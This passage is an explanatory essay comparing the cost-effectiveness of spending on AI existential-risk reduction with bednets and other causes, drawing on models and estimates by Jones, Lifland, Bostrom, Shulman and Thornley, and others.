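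The full model adds limits on what spending can achieve. In the main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in about a decade, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With no weight given to future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

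A 5 percent risk spread over a century is close to Jones's case of a 0.5 percent risk in a decade, for which the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 8.3 percent of GDP. The superforecasters' figure comes to about 0.05 percent per decade, and with Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend on reducing a risk that small is zero.

That zero results from the model's assumption that even the first dollars spent do little to reduce risk. Spending the first $28 billion, about a thousandth of US GDP, would remove only about one part in 2,900 of the risk. The careers organization 80,000 Hours once guessed that $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1 percent. If that takes 30 years, as Lifland assumes, the cost is $3 billion, and each dollar reduces risk more than 200 times as much as in Jones's model. If that guess is roughly right, some research is worth funding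 even at 0.38 percent.

The large sums should be treated with equal caution. In the United States, 8.3 percent of GDP is more than $2 trillion a year, while Shulman and Thornley could find uses for only about $10 billion on AI over a decade. Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. These fractions depend on the ranges Jones chose for the assumptions, so they aren't the probability that spending is worthwhile.

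### What a donor would pay

A US government agency only has to show that the benefits to Americans justify its spending. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive can compare AI safety with the cheapest way to save a life anywhere, which costs $4,500, less than 1/1,500 of the agency's $7 million per life.

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), Scott Alexander argued that advocates of reducing existential risk should stop opening with people in the year 30,000, because AI might kill "you and everyone you know." He thought longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would rarely disagree in practice. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through GiveWell-style charities. He thought $30 million spent on existential risk could probably achieve a much better chance than that.

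Lifland replied that this wasn't obvious. At Alexander's price, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion. One proposed fund aimed to do it for $100 million to $1 billion. The upper end of that range is only a third of Alexander's figure, a difference well within the error of such guesses. As a commenter added, the fund's target was only what its proposer thought worth paying, which doesn't show that anyone can reduce the risk at that price.

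Lifland then estimated the cost of saving one living person, or doing an equal amount of good, through several causes:

| Cause | Rough cost per life |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

AI ranks first, but Lifland concluded that the causes were about equally cost-effective, because many of the figures could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. Lifland lowered the pandemic figure from $104,167 to $1,000 because the source had called its estimate conservative and the work would also prevent smaller outbreaks. The animal figure depends on how many chickens are counted as equal to one human. On the strictest person-affecting view, the animal work may be worth almost nothing, since most of the chickens that would benefit haven't hatched yet.

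Lifland's cost of $375 per life saved assumes a 10 percent risk that AI kills everyone now living. If $3 billion still cuts the risk by 1 percent of its value, the survey's 5 percent risk gives a cost of about $730 per life. Correcting for disempowerment and time raises this to about $3,700, which is only slightly better than bednets. The superforecasters' estimate gives about $9,600, or $18,000 after the correction for time, which makes bednets clearly better.

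A donor who accepts the 5 percent estimate and counts only people now living has reason to take AI safety seriously, but no clear reason to put it first. If safety research is a tenth as effective as 80,000 Hours guessed, bednets are far more cost-effective.

### Whether to multiply guesses

All these calculations multiply several guesses. If the risk, the share of it that is extinction, and the effect of research could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. GiveWell's $4,500 is also an estimate, but it draws on years of work and on programs with observable results.

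In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such probabilities at all. They call the practice "pseudo-quantification" because putting a number on speculation makes the speculation look like evidence. They accept that conclusive evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late, but point out that governments have to prioritize, and give alien invasion as an example of a risk governments don't worry much about.

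Comparing causes makes the problem worse, because a donor who funds whichever of twenty speculative projects has the best estimate will tend to pick one that somebody has overestimated. Bednets carry little of this risk because their estimate has less room for error. A cautious donor could therefore reasonably require the estimate for AI safety to be several times better than the one for bednets, which it isn't after the corrections.

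*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as one tool among several. Stating probabilities lets others track who forecasts AI progress well. That helps with questions answered within a few years, but it can't directly test anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

A better defense is that a government can't avoid making a judgment. If it spends nothing on AI safety, it is acting as if the risk were tiny or the research useless. Even without an exact probability, officials can ask how small the risk would have to be before the spending stopped making sense.

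Shulman and Thornley can make the case for spending on pandemics without guessing about unprecedented disasters. They note that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that pandemics this bad have occurred roughly once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they consider would cost. AI has no comparable record of past disasters, so the case for spending on AI safety depends much more on expert opinion.

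### AI that saves living people

Advanced AI might also save many of the people it endangers. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and aging, and argues that superintelligence could cure both. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person would have about 1,400 years left instead of 40. Launching superintelligence would then raise average life expectancy as long as

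(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the limit would be 33 percent, still far above the 5 percent in the surveys.

Few people would accept anything close to those odds. Bostrom points out that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and his later models allow for such caution. According to *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion of the paper, he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as his overall view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

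If only living people count, Bostrom's argument is a strong objection to banning advanced AI but a much weaker one to safety research. If a successful launch would give everyone 1,400 years, a failed one would deprive each person of 35 times as many years as an ordinary remaining lifetime. Making the launch safer is therefore worth more on Bostrom's assumptions, provided the work doesn't take too long.

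With a 5 percent risk, his simplest model of timing favors waiting over launching at once only if safety work cuts the risk by more than about 37 percent a year. If safety work halved the risk every year, the best delay would be about seven months. His more detailed models often favor a short pause once the system exists and researchers can test it.

Safer technology could also lead developers to launch earlier. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that it can be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more. If developers launch as soon as the risk falls to a level they can tolerate, some of the benefit of safety research will be an earlier launch instead of a safer one. An earlier launch might also save living people, but it makes the number of deaths prevented by research even harder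 to estimate.

### Where future generations still change the answer

The first money spent on a neglected problem usually does the most good. A commenter on Lifland's post guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was very cost-effective, but that later donations might achieve only a tenth to a hundredth as much per dollar. The corrected cost of $3,700 per living person saved would then rise to between $37,000 and $370,000.

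At those prices, a donor who counts only living people should give to bednets, but a government might still pay. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if the US government paid the whole cost and counted only its own citizens, it would spend roughly $900,000 to $9 million per American saved. Most of that range is below the $7 million that Shulman and Thornley use, and all of it is below the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million. A longtermist who values the future at 100 times the present would accept even the highest of these prices.

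Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy built on longtermism. They reason that the most promising measures already pass a cost-benefit test, and that each measure adopted reduces the benefit of the next. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk to 0.5 percent, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

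This is plausible, but they give no data on how quickly returns diminish for AI safety. If each additional $10 billion kept removing a similar share of the risk, longtermists would want to keep spending long after everyone else had stopped. Jones found that giving weight to just one future generation, equal in size to the present one, raised optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

Concern for the future also affects which disasters take priority. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent, but the chance that one permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1 percent. If such a war would kill 5 billion people, the expected death toll is 250 million. The figure for AI is 205 million if extinction makes up half of the survey's 5 percent risk. Someone who counts only people now living would therefore worry about the two roughly equally, while a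 longtermist would worry far more about AI.

Some projects make sense only for the sake of future generations. Refuges, for instance, could let a small group survive a catastrophe and rebuild, but they would save very few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments fund them only up to the amount citizens are willing to pay. If each American would pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion.

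In a reply to Alexander, the philosopher William MacAskill called the agreement between longtermists and other people "very fragile." It could end as more money goes into preventing existential risks and the cheapest opportunities run out. He also expected that some people who heard about AI's importance but didn't care about the far future would decide the chance of a much longer life was worth the danger and try to speed AI up.
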